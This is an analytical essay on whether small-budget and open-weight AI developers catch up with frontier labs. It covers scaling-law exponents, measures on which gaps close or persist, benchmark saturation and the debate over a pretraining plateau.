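How soon small budgets catch up depends on the exponent, and researchers disagree about its value. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 data points from a chart in the Chinchilla paper and fitted the formula again. It got a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69 and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Its constants imply an exponent of 0.178. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured 0.093 in experiments with small models. It suggests that the Chinchilla figure is higher because the Chinchilla team used different text and split it into tokens differently.

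Kaplan's team reported the lowest exponents, 0.050 when the developer uses compute optimally and 0.057 in the version that *Meek Models* and Pearce and Song quote. Putting each exponent into the peak formula gives the following dates.

| Exponent | Where it comes from | Removable loss cut by ten times more compute | Gap peaks in year | Gap falls to a tenth of the starting removable loss in year |
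|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.178 | Besiroglu and colleagues | 34% | 2.9 | 9 |
| 0.155 | Chinchilla, original fit | 30% | 3.3 | 10 |
| 0.093 | Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | 19% | 5.6 | 17 |
| 0.057 | Kaplan, as later papers quote it | 12% | 9.1 | 28 |
| 0.050 | Kaplan, optimal use of compute | 11% | 10.3 | 32 |

A lower exponent stretches the curve in time without changing its shape, so the gap always peaks at about 24% of the starting removable loss and always closes eventually. But a forecast that small budgets will catch up in ten years is much more useful to a company planning its next data centre than a forecast of thirty years. The growth rates matter less than the exponent. With the figures that Fogelson and colleagues adopted in 2026 (1.36 for hardware, 2.8 for algorithms and 3.0 for spending), the peak moves only from 3.3 to 3.5 years.

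There are good reasons to discount the two lowest exponents. Kaplan's team didn't count the weights that turn tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of a small model, and fitted a curve without a floor. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate models of the sizes Kaplan's team had used, then counted weights and fitted the curve in Kaplan's way. They got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069, so most of the disagreement comes from the method. Fits without a floor seem to produce low values. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the literature and finds an exponent of about 0.05 in nearly all such fits.

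The Chinchilla formula may not hold so far beyond the data it was fitted to. By year 10 the frontier model uses about 3 × 10^31 effective operations, hundreds of millions of times more than the Chinchilla experiments used. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes its original data well but predicts less accurately the further it is extrapolated beyond the compute of the models in the fit. Shorter extrapolations have succeeded. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code by fitting a curve with a floor to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

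### From loss to ability

Nobody buys a model for its loss, so Gundlach and colleagues tried several ways of turning loss into something closer to usefulness. They began with scores on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. They estimated each model's loss from its size and training data, then fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the scores:

score = b + M / (1 + e^(−k(L − x)))

L is the loss, and b, M, k and x are fitted constants, with k negative because scores rise as loss falls. On this curve, a given fall in loss raises scores a lot for middling models but only a little for very weak or strong ones. The gap in scores therefore starts small, grows large while the frontier model is on the steep part of the curve and the small developer's model is not, and closes once both are near the top. Some of this narrowing happens simply because MMLU has a maximum score.

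They then considered tasks with several steps, all of which must be right. If a model gets one step right with probability q, it gets p steps right with probability q^p. The more steps a task has, the longer the frontier developer keeps its advantage. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 90%, the first completes a twenty-step task 82% of the time and the second 12%.

The paper also finds that the largest gap shrinks as the number of steps increases, but this is because no model in the sample scored above about 80%. The best possible result on five steps was therefore 0.8^5, or 33%, and no gap could be wider than that. With a ceiling of 99%, the limit would be 95%. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the effect would be weaker for tasks on which models can become highly accurate.

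The third approach compares the models on human text instead of exams. An ideal observer reads the text one token at a time, sees how much probability each model gave to the token that came next, and stops when it has enough evidence to decide which model predicts better. If the observer accepts a 5% chance of error, the expected number of tokens is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss. With the default numbers, that is 13 tokens at the peak, 30 in year 10 and 220 in year 20.

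The observer needs more tokens to tell the models apart as the years pass, which Gundlach and colleagues take as a sign that the models are becoming indistinguishable. But after twenty years it would still need only 220 tokens, the length of a long paragraph. A real reader would need more text, which the paper accounts for by multiplying the number of tokens by a factor. The paper also notes that the observer would need less on specialist text. Small average differences in loss may therefore be easier to notice than the curve suggests.

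### A fixed budget for running models

Most people only want to run a language model, not train one, and the calculation gives much faster convergence for them. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a user who can pay one cent per million tokens. They assume the price of running a model of a given quality falls by a factor of nine each year, the slowest of the published estimates they considered, so each year the user can run a model that is effectively nine times larger.

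A model trained with the best mix of size and data needs roughly the square of that increase in training compute, because the amount of text grows along with the model. A ninefold larger model therefore corresponds to 81 times more training compute. Multiplied by 2.8 for better training algorithms, the effective compute behind the model that the user can afford grows about 227 times a year, against 14 times for the frontier. The user soon reaches the largest model in existence and stops there, since there is nothing bigger to run. (The paper's printed formula for this gap subtracts the losses in the wrong order, but its graph shows the intended result.)

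Cheap running costs could give everyone access to near-frontier ability while no open-weight developer gets any closer to the leaders. Users get cheap access to a good model because another company has paid to train it, and that company may well be OpenAI or Google selling a small closed model.

Gundlach and colleagues also adopt other researchers' proposal that inference compute can substitute for training compute, so that doubling one makes up for halving the other. If so, inference compute multiplies effective compute, and its returns diminish along the same curve.

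### What the paper's data showed

The evidence in the paper is thin, as its authors acknowledge. They used scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to compare the best model overall with the best one priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens. The gap had narrowed considerably by 2025, as predicted for users with a fixed running budget. The comparison suits the argument, but it includes closed models as well as open ones, and prices reflect competition and discounts as well as cost. MMLU-Pro also has a maximum score, as MMLU does.

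Gundlach and colleagues found no such support for developers with a fixed training budget. They lacked reliable figures for training compute, so they used the number of weights as a stand-in and followed models with about 7 billion weights. The gap between these models and the best ones looked constant or growing. Models of that size were state of the art around 2023, so the formula predicts that the gap will peak around 2027. A gap that was still growing in 2025 doesn't contradict that. But the gap in MMLU-Pro scores was widest in 2023 and 2024, which the researchers say falls outside their forecast if the trend is real.

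The number of weights is also a poor measure of training effort. Developers often train small models on far more text than the Chinchilla formula recommends, or on the output of larger models, because small models are cheaper to run. In addition, only open models have published sizes. The paper's data therefore support convergence for people who run models, but don't show whether it holds for people who train them.

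### Do the assumptions hold?

The calculation assumes that both developers are approaching the same floor, set by one fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues argue that models converge because predicting this text takes a limited number of abilities, and larger models learn increasingly rare and narrow ones. They therefore doubt that their result applies to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can teach skills beyond imitation. With these methods, the frontier developer may be on a different curve with much more left to gain.

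Even on human text, average loss can hide an important difference between models. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on correct arithmetic, and a model that can't do arithmetic has a loss 2 nats higher on those tokens. Its average loss is then only 0.002 nats higher, a sixth of the gap that remains in year 20, but a customer who needs arithmetic would notice the difference at once. Gundlach and colleagues raise this problem themselves, with elementary maths as their example.

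They have a similar doubt about adversarial settings, in which a model competes against others. A sprinter who is 1% faster wins nearly every race, and a player with more compute can look for positions its opponent has never seen. Experiments with board games suggest that a player whose compute keeps growing could keep pulling ahead, although returns may diminish again as both sides approach perfect play. Security and financial trading probably work somewhat like this. The 2026 sequel by Fogelson and colleagues examines whether convergence in loss implies convergence on other measures.

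The next assumption is that every developer benefits equally from better algorithms. Some of the same researchers tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and their results weaken it. They trained small transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older kind of network, and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same loss. The transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at an easy loss target and 29 times more efficient at a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute used for large models in 2023, they estimated that an early transformer was 352 times more efficient. Big developers therefore gained far more from the transformer than small ones did.

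The team estimates that algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in a decade for training runs of about 10^16 operations, less than hardware did. That is about 1.35-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold. If the small developer's algorithms improved at that rate while the frontier's still improved 2.8-fold a year, the gap in loss would peak at 0.41 instead of 0.20 and would still be 0.30 after ten years. This assumption is pessimistic, because the $1,000 developer starts with 10,000 times more compute than those runs used and would gain more from good algorithms. The team's largest models had only 29 million weights, so the figure of 352 is a long extrapolation.

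Secrecy could also slow the small developer. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. Progress common to all developers cut the compute needed for a given MMLU-Pro score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, which is at least as fast as the 2.8-fold a year in the *Meek Models* calculation. But some developers used compute up to 61 times more efficiently than small, little-known ones, and that advantage doesn't automatically spread.

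The same study found that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, where compute grew about 5,000-fold over the period. Mertens and colleagues conclude that developers without access to more compute will probably fall behind. This conflicts less with *Meek Models*, which Thompson also co-wrote, than it seems to. The study's 809 models come from a few years when the leaders were raising their budgets very quickly, and the *Meek Models* formula also shows a small developer falling behind under those conditions. Below the frontier, the study found that the compute major developers needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold.

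Published research reaches open-weight developers. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists innovations used in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Both use the transformer, which came from an American company, and a method of tracking word order that came from a Chinese one. Some of the later innovations took 10^21 or 10^22 operations to develop, 10 to 100 times the small developer's first budget. A developer with a $1,000 budget can use such methods but could hardly have discovered them, so it depends on richer developers continuing to publish. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the gap in loss would still close eventually if shared progress slowed but didn't stop.

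The $1,000 developer is also unrepresentative of the companies that release open-weight models. Even GPT-2 cost at least 25 times as much, and Moonshot and DeepSeek spend vastly more than that. This makes it easier for open models to catch up, since one well-funded company that publishes its weights is enough to give everyone a strong model.

Suppose such a company always spends a tenth of what the frontier developer spends. Its removable loss is always 43% higher than the frontier developer's, because 10^0.155 is 1.43. The gap shrinks from the beginning, and the lag stays at about ten months. The lags measured in 2026 were shorter, at three to six months, so either open-weight developers have more than a tenth of the leaders' effective compute or they are benefiting from something the formula leaves out, such as copying.

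But a company in this position has to multiply its budget by 3.57 every year to stay there. After five years it would be spending almost 600 times its starting budget on models that it gives away. If it stopped raising its budget, it would be in the same position as the $1,000 developer, and its lag would begin to grow.

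## Does the gap close on every measure of ability?

The gaps calculated so far are differences in loss, or in scores that have a maximum. In July 2026, Fogelson and colleagues, a team of five that included all three *Meek Models* researchers, found that the earlier paper's conclusion depends on what is measured. On some measures, a developer with a fixed budget eventually catches up with one whose spending grows exponentially, but on others the gap between the same models never closes.

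### Meek and mighty measures

Take any curve P(C) that gives a model's performance for each amount of effective training compute C. The curve has to be smooth, and it can't fall as compute rises. That second condition is mild, since a developer who gets a worse model from more compute can keep the old one. Two developers start with the same compute C₀. One's effective compute then grows by a factor of a each year and the other's by a larger factor, b. In the fixed-budget example, a is 3.92 and b is 14. After t years the gap is:

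gap(t) = P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀)

The measure is meek if this gap shrinks to zero for every starting point and every pair of growth rates with b > a > 1, and mighty otherwise. On a mighty measure, the gap can widen, but it can also settle at a constant size.

The paper's simplest result is that the gap closes on any measure with an upper limit. Both models keep improving along the same curve and neither can pass its top, so the slower one eventually catches up with the faster one.

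A measure without a limit can also be meek, but only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. This holds for well-behaved measures, whose growth relative to log log C doesn't keep speeding up and slowing down. Taking the logarithm of compute once turns the two exponential curves into straight lines that rise by log a and log b each year. The lines keep moving apart, but the ratio between them approaches log b / log a, which is 1.93 in the example. A second logarithm turns that ratio into a difference, so the gap in log log C settles at log 1.93, or 0.66. For any measure that grows more slowly, the gap shrinks to zero.

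The table applies this to the two developers, using natural logarithms.

| How performance grows with compute | What happens to the gap | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches a limit | Shrinks to zero | Meek |
| log log log C | Shrinks to zero, very slowly | Meek |
| log log C | Settles at 0.66 | Mighty |
| log C | Grows by 1.27 a year | Mighty |
| A power of C | Grows exponentially | Mighty |

Log log C grows very slowly, gaining 0.69 each time compute is squared, for instance from 10^20 operations to 10^40. Few measures in use rise that slowly without a limit, so the practical question is usually whether the measure has one.

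The classification also doesn't depend on exponential growth. If each developer's compute grew only as a power of time, every measure would keep its label, meek or mighty, but convergence would take longer.

### From errors per step to length of task

Loss is a meek measure, but a mighty one can be derived from it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start, like *Meek Models*, from tasks in which every step must be right. If a model fails at each step with probability ε, it completes n independent steps with probability (1 − ε)^n. Setting that equal to a required success rate q and solving for n gives the longest task the model can manage:

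n = log(q) / log(1 − ε) ≈ −log(q) / ε

The approximation works because log(1 − ε) is close to −ε when errors are rare. A model that fails at one step in 100 has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, while one that fails at one step in 1,000 has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps. On an exam, these two models would score 99% and 99.9%.

Fogelson and colleagues connect errors to compute through L, the removable loss on each token. Once the unavoidable part of the loss is negligible, a model picks the right token with probability of about e^(−L), so it gets an answer of T tokens right with probability of about e^(−LT). When errors are rare, the error rate is therefore about L × T, and halving it means halving L. Since L falls in proportion to C^(−0.155), where C is compute, this requires increasing compute by a factor of 2^(1/0.155), or roughly 90. That factor is very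 sensitive to the exponent, and would be about 50 with the 0.178 from the refitted Chinchilla data and about a million with Kaplan's 0.050.

Suppose both developers in the fixed-budget example start with models that fail at one step in 100, and that this error rate falls in proportion to removable loss.

| Year | Ratio of removable losses | Small developer's task length (steps) | Frontier developer's task length (steps) | Small developer's success on 100 steps | Frontier developer's success on 100 steps |
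|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 69 | 69 | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| 3.3 | 1.9 | 139 | 267 | 60.7% | 77.1% |
| 10 | 7.2 | 576 | 4,140 | 88.7% | 98.3% |
| 20 | 52 | 4,790 | 248,000 | 98.6% | 99.97% |

On the 100-step task, the frontier developer's model leads the rival model by 16 points in year 3.3, 10 points in year 10 and 1.4 points in year 20. Over the same years, it goes from handling tasks 1.9 times as long as the rival model can to handling tasks 52 times as long.

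A company that always spends a tenth of what the frontier developer spends does better. Its model's removable loss stays 43% higher than the frontier model's, so the frontier model can always handle tasks about 1.43 times as long.

### Do errors really behave like this?

Sinha and colleagues tested the idea with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list that assigned numbers to common five-letter words, then asked it on each turn to look up a word and add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right nearly every time. Larger models kept the total correct for more turns, but even the best in this experiment, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. A one-step test would therefore have given about the same score to models that differed clearly over many steps.

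However, the error rate rose once the conversation contained a model's earlier mistakes. Making the models larger didn't fix this, but reasoning training did. Reasoning also let models complete many steps in a single reply. At 80% accuracy, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. Adding up numbers is very different from office work, and the researchers consider success at it necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks.

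Tests on software tasks suggest the opposite. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares models' success rates with the time people need for the same tasks. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord found that METR's early results fitted reasonably well with a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need for the task. He changed his mind in February 2026. Ord explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that further analysis by Gus Hamilton showed that the chance of failing falls as a task proceeds, for every model examined.

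Neither pattern limits task length, but both affect how much a lower chance of failure lengthens the manageable task. If the chance of failure declines during a task in the way Hamilton found, halving it at every point makes the manageable task about 3.2 times as long, instead of twice as long. If each mistake makes further mistakes more likely, halving the chance of failure less than doubles the task's length.

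The link to loss is more doubtful than the link to task length. With the default growth rates, the frontier developer's error rate would halve about every 20 months. In METR's original trend, task length doubled every seven months, so falling pretraining loss can't fully explain that trend. The 7-fold and 52-fold ratios are best read as illustrating how the two measures diverge, not as forecasting any developer's lead.

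### Measures that come in pairs

Accuracy on a test can't exceed 100%, but the number of nines in it has no upper limit (99% is two nines, 99.9% is three, and so on). In the formula above, the logarithm of 1/ε rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, so the number of nines keeps rising as compute grows. Each extra nine takes about 2.8 million times as much compute. The frontier developer would gain one roughly every 5.6 years and the small developer every 10.9.

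The value of extra nines of accuracy depends on the work. A company that processes 10,000 invoices a month gets 100 errors at 99% accuracy and 10 at 99.9%. Reaching 99.99% prevents nine more errors a month, and reaching 99.999% prevents about one more, so the company will soon stop paying for improvements. If it instead needs thousands of consecutive steps to go right, each extra nine lets it attempt a job ten times as long.

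The gap does not close on capability indices such as the ECI. Fogelson and colleagues cite research in which such an index rises roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. A developer with a fixed budget would then fall behind by the same number of points every year, while one that always spent a tenth of the leader's budget would trail by a constant number of points. The gap on the ECI can therefore hold steady even as the gap shrinks on each of the tests that make it up.

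In chess, the two measures are win rate and playing strength. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a player's chance of winning is their strength divided by the two players' combined strength, so a player with strength 100 beats one with strength 1 in 100 games out of 101 on average. The more familiar Elo rating is Bradley–Terry strength on a logarithmic scale. In experiments with Hex, Pentago and Connect Four, strength grew as a power of training compute.

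Suppose a human champion has a strength of 1, a cheap chess program 100 and an expensive one 1,000. The cheap program beats the champion 99.0% of the time and the expensive one 99.9%, so they are nearly equal for anyone who wants to beat humans. Any budget smartphone can now beat a human champion. But the expensive program beats the cheap one in 91% of their games, and that share will rise towards 100% if the expensive program's strength grows faster. In some games, draws and perfect play can limit how strong a program gets.

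Time horizon and success rate on tasks of a fixed length are the two measures that matter most for working models. Fogelson and colleagues built a stylized example from METR's seven-month doubling time for time horizon. They started a frontier model and a fixed-budget model level with GPT-4 in March 2023, then had the fixed-budget model follow the same trend at 55% of the speed. On one-hour tasks, the gap in success rate peaks in autumn 2026, when the frontier model succeeds 84% of the time and the fixed-budget model 50%. By early 2033, both succeed more than 97% of the time. Over the same period, the gap in time horizon grows from about six hours to about 14,000 hours, or seven years of full-time work.

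On four-hour tasks the gap is larger, peaking at 47 points around the end of 2027. Applying the same curve to tasks that take a person a month puts the peak at 74 points in late 2031. The gap eventually closes on each of these tasks, but it is always still wide on some longer task. Time horizon is a powerful measure because it keeps moving to those longer tasks.

These measures track the effects of training compute, and inference compute may behave differently. Even if one user can make ever more attempts at a problem than another and has some way to check the answers, neither can solve more than 100% of problems, so the gap closes on that measure. Fogelson and colleagues also point to experiments in which Elo ratings level off as a program gets more computation per move, and to sharply diminishing returns in time horizon when agents spend more compute on each task. Extra training may therefore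 sustain a lead in cases where extra inference compute would not.

### How a saturated benchmark makes models look equal

As models near the maximum score on a benchmark, the differences between their scores shrink. Suppose one model gets 98% of 1,000 questions right and another gets 99%. By the usual calculation, chance could just about explain a one-point gap, so the test can't reliably separate them. Yet the second model makes half as many mistakes, and if that is also true on real work, it can handle tasks twice as long.

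*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in 60 text benchmarks. It calls a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest that seems achievable. It divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the expected noise, and found high or very high saturation in 29 benchmarks. Keeping the questions secret didn't seem to help, although only four benchmarks did so. Benchmarks with more questions stayed useful for longer, partly because a longer test can detect smaller differences between models.

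The figure of 29 depends on how they estimated noise. They treated a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100, to stop very large tests from dominating the results. When they used the full number of questions, fewer than one benchmark in five stayed in the same saturation category, though the ranking from least to most saturated hardly changed.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds the same compression of scores across 39 models and 14 benchmarks. It measures a benchmark's usefulness by the spread of scores among models released around the same time, and that spread disappears as the leading models approach the maximum score.

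Faulty questions can lower the highest achievable score on a test. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, included tasks whose automatic checks rejected correct solutions. Scores on such a test can flatten well below 100% while the models keep improving.

Trailing models can look strongest on tests that leading developers no longer report. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that Indian models had their best results on MMLU and MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no scores on either test, perhaps because the tests were saturated, though companies also leave out results for commercial reasons. For this reason, Cloutier and colleagues choose a new set of benchmarks for each era instead of comparing models from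 every period on a single set.

Saturation can also reflect real equality. If a benchmark tests a well-defined job well and every leading model has mastered that job, the models are interchangeable for it. Akhtar and colleagues make this distinction. A tie near 100% is good evidence that models have converged on the tested task, but weak evidence that they have converged in general ability.

Even a strong measure can stop showing a difference between models, because researchers estimate it from a limited set of tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its success rates and finding the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, so it needs tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and the newsletter Understanding AI noted that METR's estimate for it ranged from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion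 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Small analytical choices also affect the estimates more for the most capable models. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing one statistical mistake lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

METR later added much longer tasks to its tests, as well as some that call for judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. The November update that introduced these tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the models as both improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

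A twofold lead in time horizon can represent a small or a large difference in ability, depending on the horizons being compared. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

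### What the theorems leave out

Some rewards depend only on who comes first. If a government gives a contract to the best model, the frontier developer can win every time, even with a lead too small to notice. Income would then not converge even if ability did. Fogelson and colleagues accept that their framework doesn't cover such cases, because the reward depends on several models at once and not on one model's compute. Chance reduces the leader's advantage, since the best model doesn't win every contest, and win rates can capture this effect.

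The theorems also assume that both developers are on the same curve. As long as some progress is shared, private algorithms only delay convergence on a meek measure, but private data could prevent it. Suppose the leading company has records of how experts do a particular job, and no model can score above 80% on that job without them. The leader could approach 100% while its rivals approached 80%, and the gap would last even though the measure has a limit.

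The theorems also don't establish when the gap will close. On any meek measure where a gap opens, it grows before it shrinks, and the growing phase can last long enough for companies to make fortunes. A proof that cheap models will eventually manage month-long tasks is little help to a customer who needs those tasks done in 2031.

Fogelson and colleagues consider revenue especially important because their argument assumes that investment will keep rising. Developers will keep multiplying their budgets only if customers pay enough for the results. If revenue stops growing, the gap in compute will eventually shrink, and the frontier developer could lose its lead even on a mighty measure. Revenue that keeps pace with spending would be evidence that buyers still value the extra ability.

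Revenue is an imperfect measure of ability because it also depends on prices, how many people have heard of a product, and how easily customers can leave. Strong competition could hold revenue down even while the best models did extremely valuable work, with most of the benefit going to customers. Revenue is a better guide to whether the spending race can continue than to which model is more capable.

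### Which measure fits which use?

Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use the same coding agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants each piece to be right. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project and accepts some risk of failure. Cheap models will eventually be as good as expensive ones for the first engineer, but the second will keep seeing a difference. The same division applies to other uses.

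| Use | What the user values | Does the frontier keep its advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing email | Accuracy on a fixed, short task | No |
| Code that a person checks every few hours | Accuracy on each piece | No |
| Long projects without supervision | Length of task | Yes |
| Trading or security against a well-equipped rival | Being better than the rival | Yes, unless both approach perfect play |
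| Instructions for a known dangerous procedure | Reaching a fixed level of ability | No |

The last row matters for regulation. If a model causes most of its potential harm once it can reliably guide a novice through a procedure, developers with small budgets will eventually be able to build such a model. Limiting a rival country's access to chips would then only delay its progress. But the number of targets an attacker can reach and the speed at which an attacking model adapts to defenders have no obvious limit.

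Buyers already seem to make this distinction. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, observe that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 isn't worth its price for many tasks. Their GDPx benchmark concentrates on fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and leaves out fields such as real estate. GDPx is therefore a good test of whether the frontier is still moving, but a poor guide to how much of the economy needs frontier models.

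The strongest reason to expect lasting differences is that much valuable work takes a long time. Sinha and colleagues note that employers often pay people by the hour, so a model's economic value may depend on how long a task it can complete. But the value of being able to complete longer tasks depends on whether the work can be divided up and checked.

Suppose a project consists of 100 one-hour pieces, and one model gets each piece right 90% of the time and another 99%. Without checks, the weaker model finishes the project correctly about once in 38,000 tries and the stronger one 37% of the time. If a cheap and reliable test catches every mistake, each model can repeat the pieces it gets wrong. The weaker model then needs an average of 111 attempts to complete all 100 pieces and the stronger one 101, so a buyer would choose the weaker model if it cost 10% less per attempt. Software projects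 with good automated tests sometimes come close to this second case, but research projects often don't, because a mistake in the first week may go unnoticed for months.

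## Has pretraining reached a plateau?

The calculations so far assume that the leading developers keep lowering their pretraining loss. Pretraining has not reached a plateau, although it went through a long pause at one leading company, OpenAI. In late 2024 many people in the industry thought loss had nearly stopped falling. The base model of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, predicted code hardly better than GPT-4 had in March 2023. Loss then began to fall again, and since February 2026 it has dropped about seven times faster than it did between 2022 and 2025.

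### Three claims in one word

A plateau in pretraining may mean that returns are diminishing, that results fall short of the scaling laws, or that progress per year has slowed. Scaling laws have always predicted diminishing returns, so a smaller gain from each extra dollar is expected. For this reason, *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, a short note on the essayist Gwern Branwen's website, uses "diminishing returns" only for results worse than the known power laws predict.

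Suppose a model has 1.00 of removable loss, and the scaling law predicts that ten times more compute will cut it to 0.70. A developer that reaches 0.70 has seen the diminishing returns the law predicts. If it reaches only 0.80, something is wrong with its data, its methods or the law. If it takes three years to increase its compute tenfold, instead of the 17 months it would have taken at the old rate of fivefold growth a year, its yearly progress slows even though the law still holds.

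The forecast that open models will catch the frontier depends on a lasting slowdown. If models were improving less than the scaling law predicts, that would be a good reason to expect one. But if pretraining has slowed only because companies moved their compute to other uses, they can move it back.

### How the belief took hold

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic a few days later. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. In a talk at the NeurIPS conference that December, he compared data to fossil fuel and said that pretraining in its familiar form would have to end, because compute keeps growing but there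 is only one internet.

In January 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs lead to more capable AI, just as growing evidence suggested that this approach might be reaching its limits.

OpenAI released Orion, then its largest model, as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Many users liked its writing and broad knowledge, but smaller reasoning models beat it at mathematics and programming. It cost developers $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o, and OpenAI withdrew it from its developer service that July. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released in August, took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, whereas each earlier GPT generation had used far more than the one before.

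All this was good evidence that companies had stopped releasing ever larger models, but weak evidence that the scaling law had failed. The press reports relied on unnamed insiders, and no company had published its models' losses. A model can also disappoint people even when it reaches the loss its makers predicted.

AI progress as a whole did not slow down either, and some of the fastest progress yet came while people were debating whether pretraining had plateaued. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of its four measures of capability around the time the first reasoning models appeared. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools.

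### Why the largest models stopped growing

Sutskever's explanation was a shortage of text. Other explanations are the cost of running large models, a shift of compute to RL, and engineering trouble. These explanations lead to different forecasts, because a shortage of text gets worse as models grow, while a company can overcome the rest.

Developers can reach the limits of human text much sooner than the Chinchilla formula suggests, because they prefer smaller models trained on more text, which cost less to run. The formula is roughly 20 training tokens for each weight, so a run of 10^26 operations would train a model with about 0.9 trillion weights on 18 trillion tokens. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports that leading models use up to 100 times the recommended ratio. At that extreme, the same compute would train a model with a tenth of the weights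 on ten times the text, or about 180 trillion tokens. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text.

Loss can stay flat while methods improve, because a developer can use the improvement to make a smaller, cheaper model instead of lowering loss. GPT-4o had almost the same loss as GPT-4 in OpenAI's later measurements but was much cheaper to use.

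Epoch AI explained GPT-5 by the shift to RL. At the time, extra compute seemed to improve models more when spent on RL than on pretraining, and OpenAI had limited time to train and test the model.

The case for engineering trouble comes mostly from gw, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. On gw's account, the company then fixed its problems, applied the improvements it had saved up, and used computing capacity that had been waiting for a working pretraining run. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming together at once.

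This is plausible, since large runs fail in ways that small ones don't. Patel and Han give examples: the adjustments to the weights can explode or vanish, memory can run out, and training can become impractically slow. They argue that much research on model design has made it possible to use more compute by removing such obstacles. But gw presents the account as a default hypothesis and doesn't claim to know that it is true.

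### Gemini 3 and Claude Mythos

Google disputed the idea of a wall when it released Gemini 3 in November 2025. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited improvements in both pretraining and later training. He said the jump from Gemini 2.5 was as large as any the team had seen, and that he saw no walls ahead. Google had a new product to sell and published no training-loss figures to support these claims.

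Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was a clearer jump in ability, though how clear depends on the index. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos on the ECI's existing trend. On Anthropic's own version of the index, which probably uses a larger set of internal tests, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months.

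Outside estimates of the size of the Mythos training run were guesses, and they may have been too high. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that outsiders often overestimate the compute behind its models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, quotes him as saying that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations, and many took far fewer. Mythos Preview could be an exception, since he said this only of most models.

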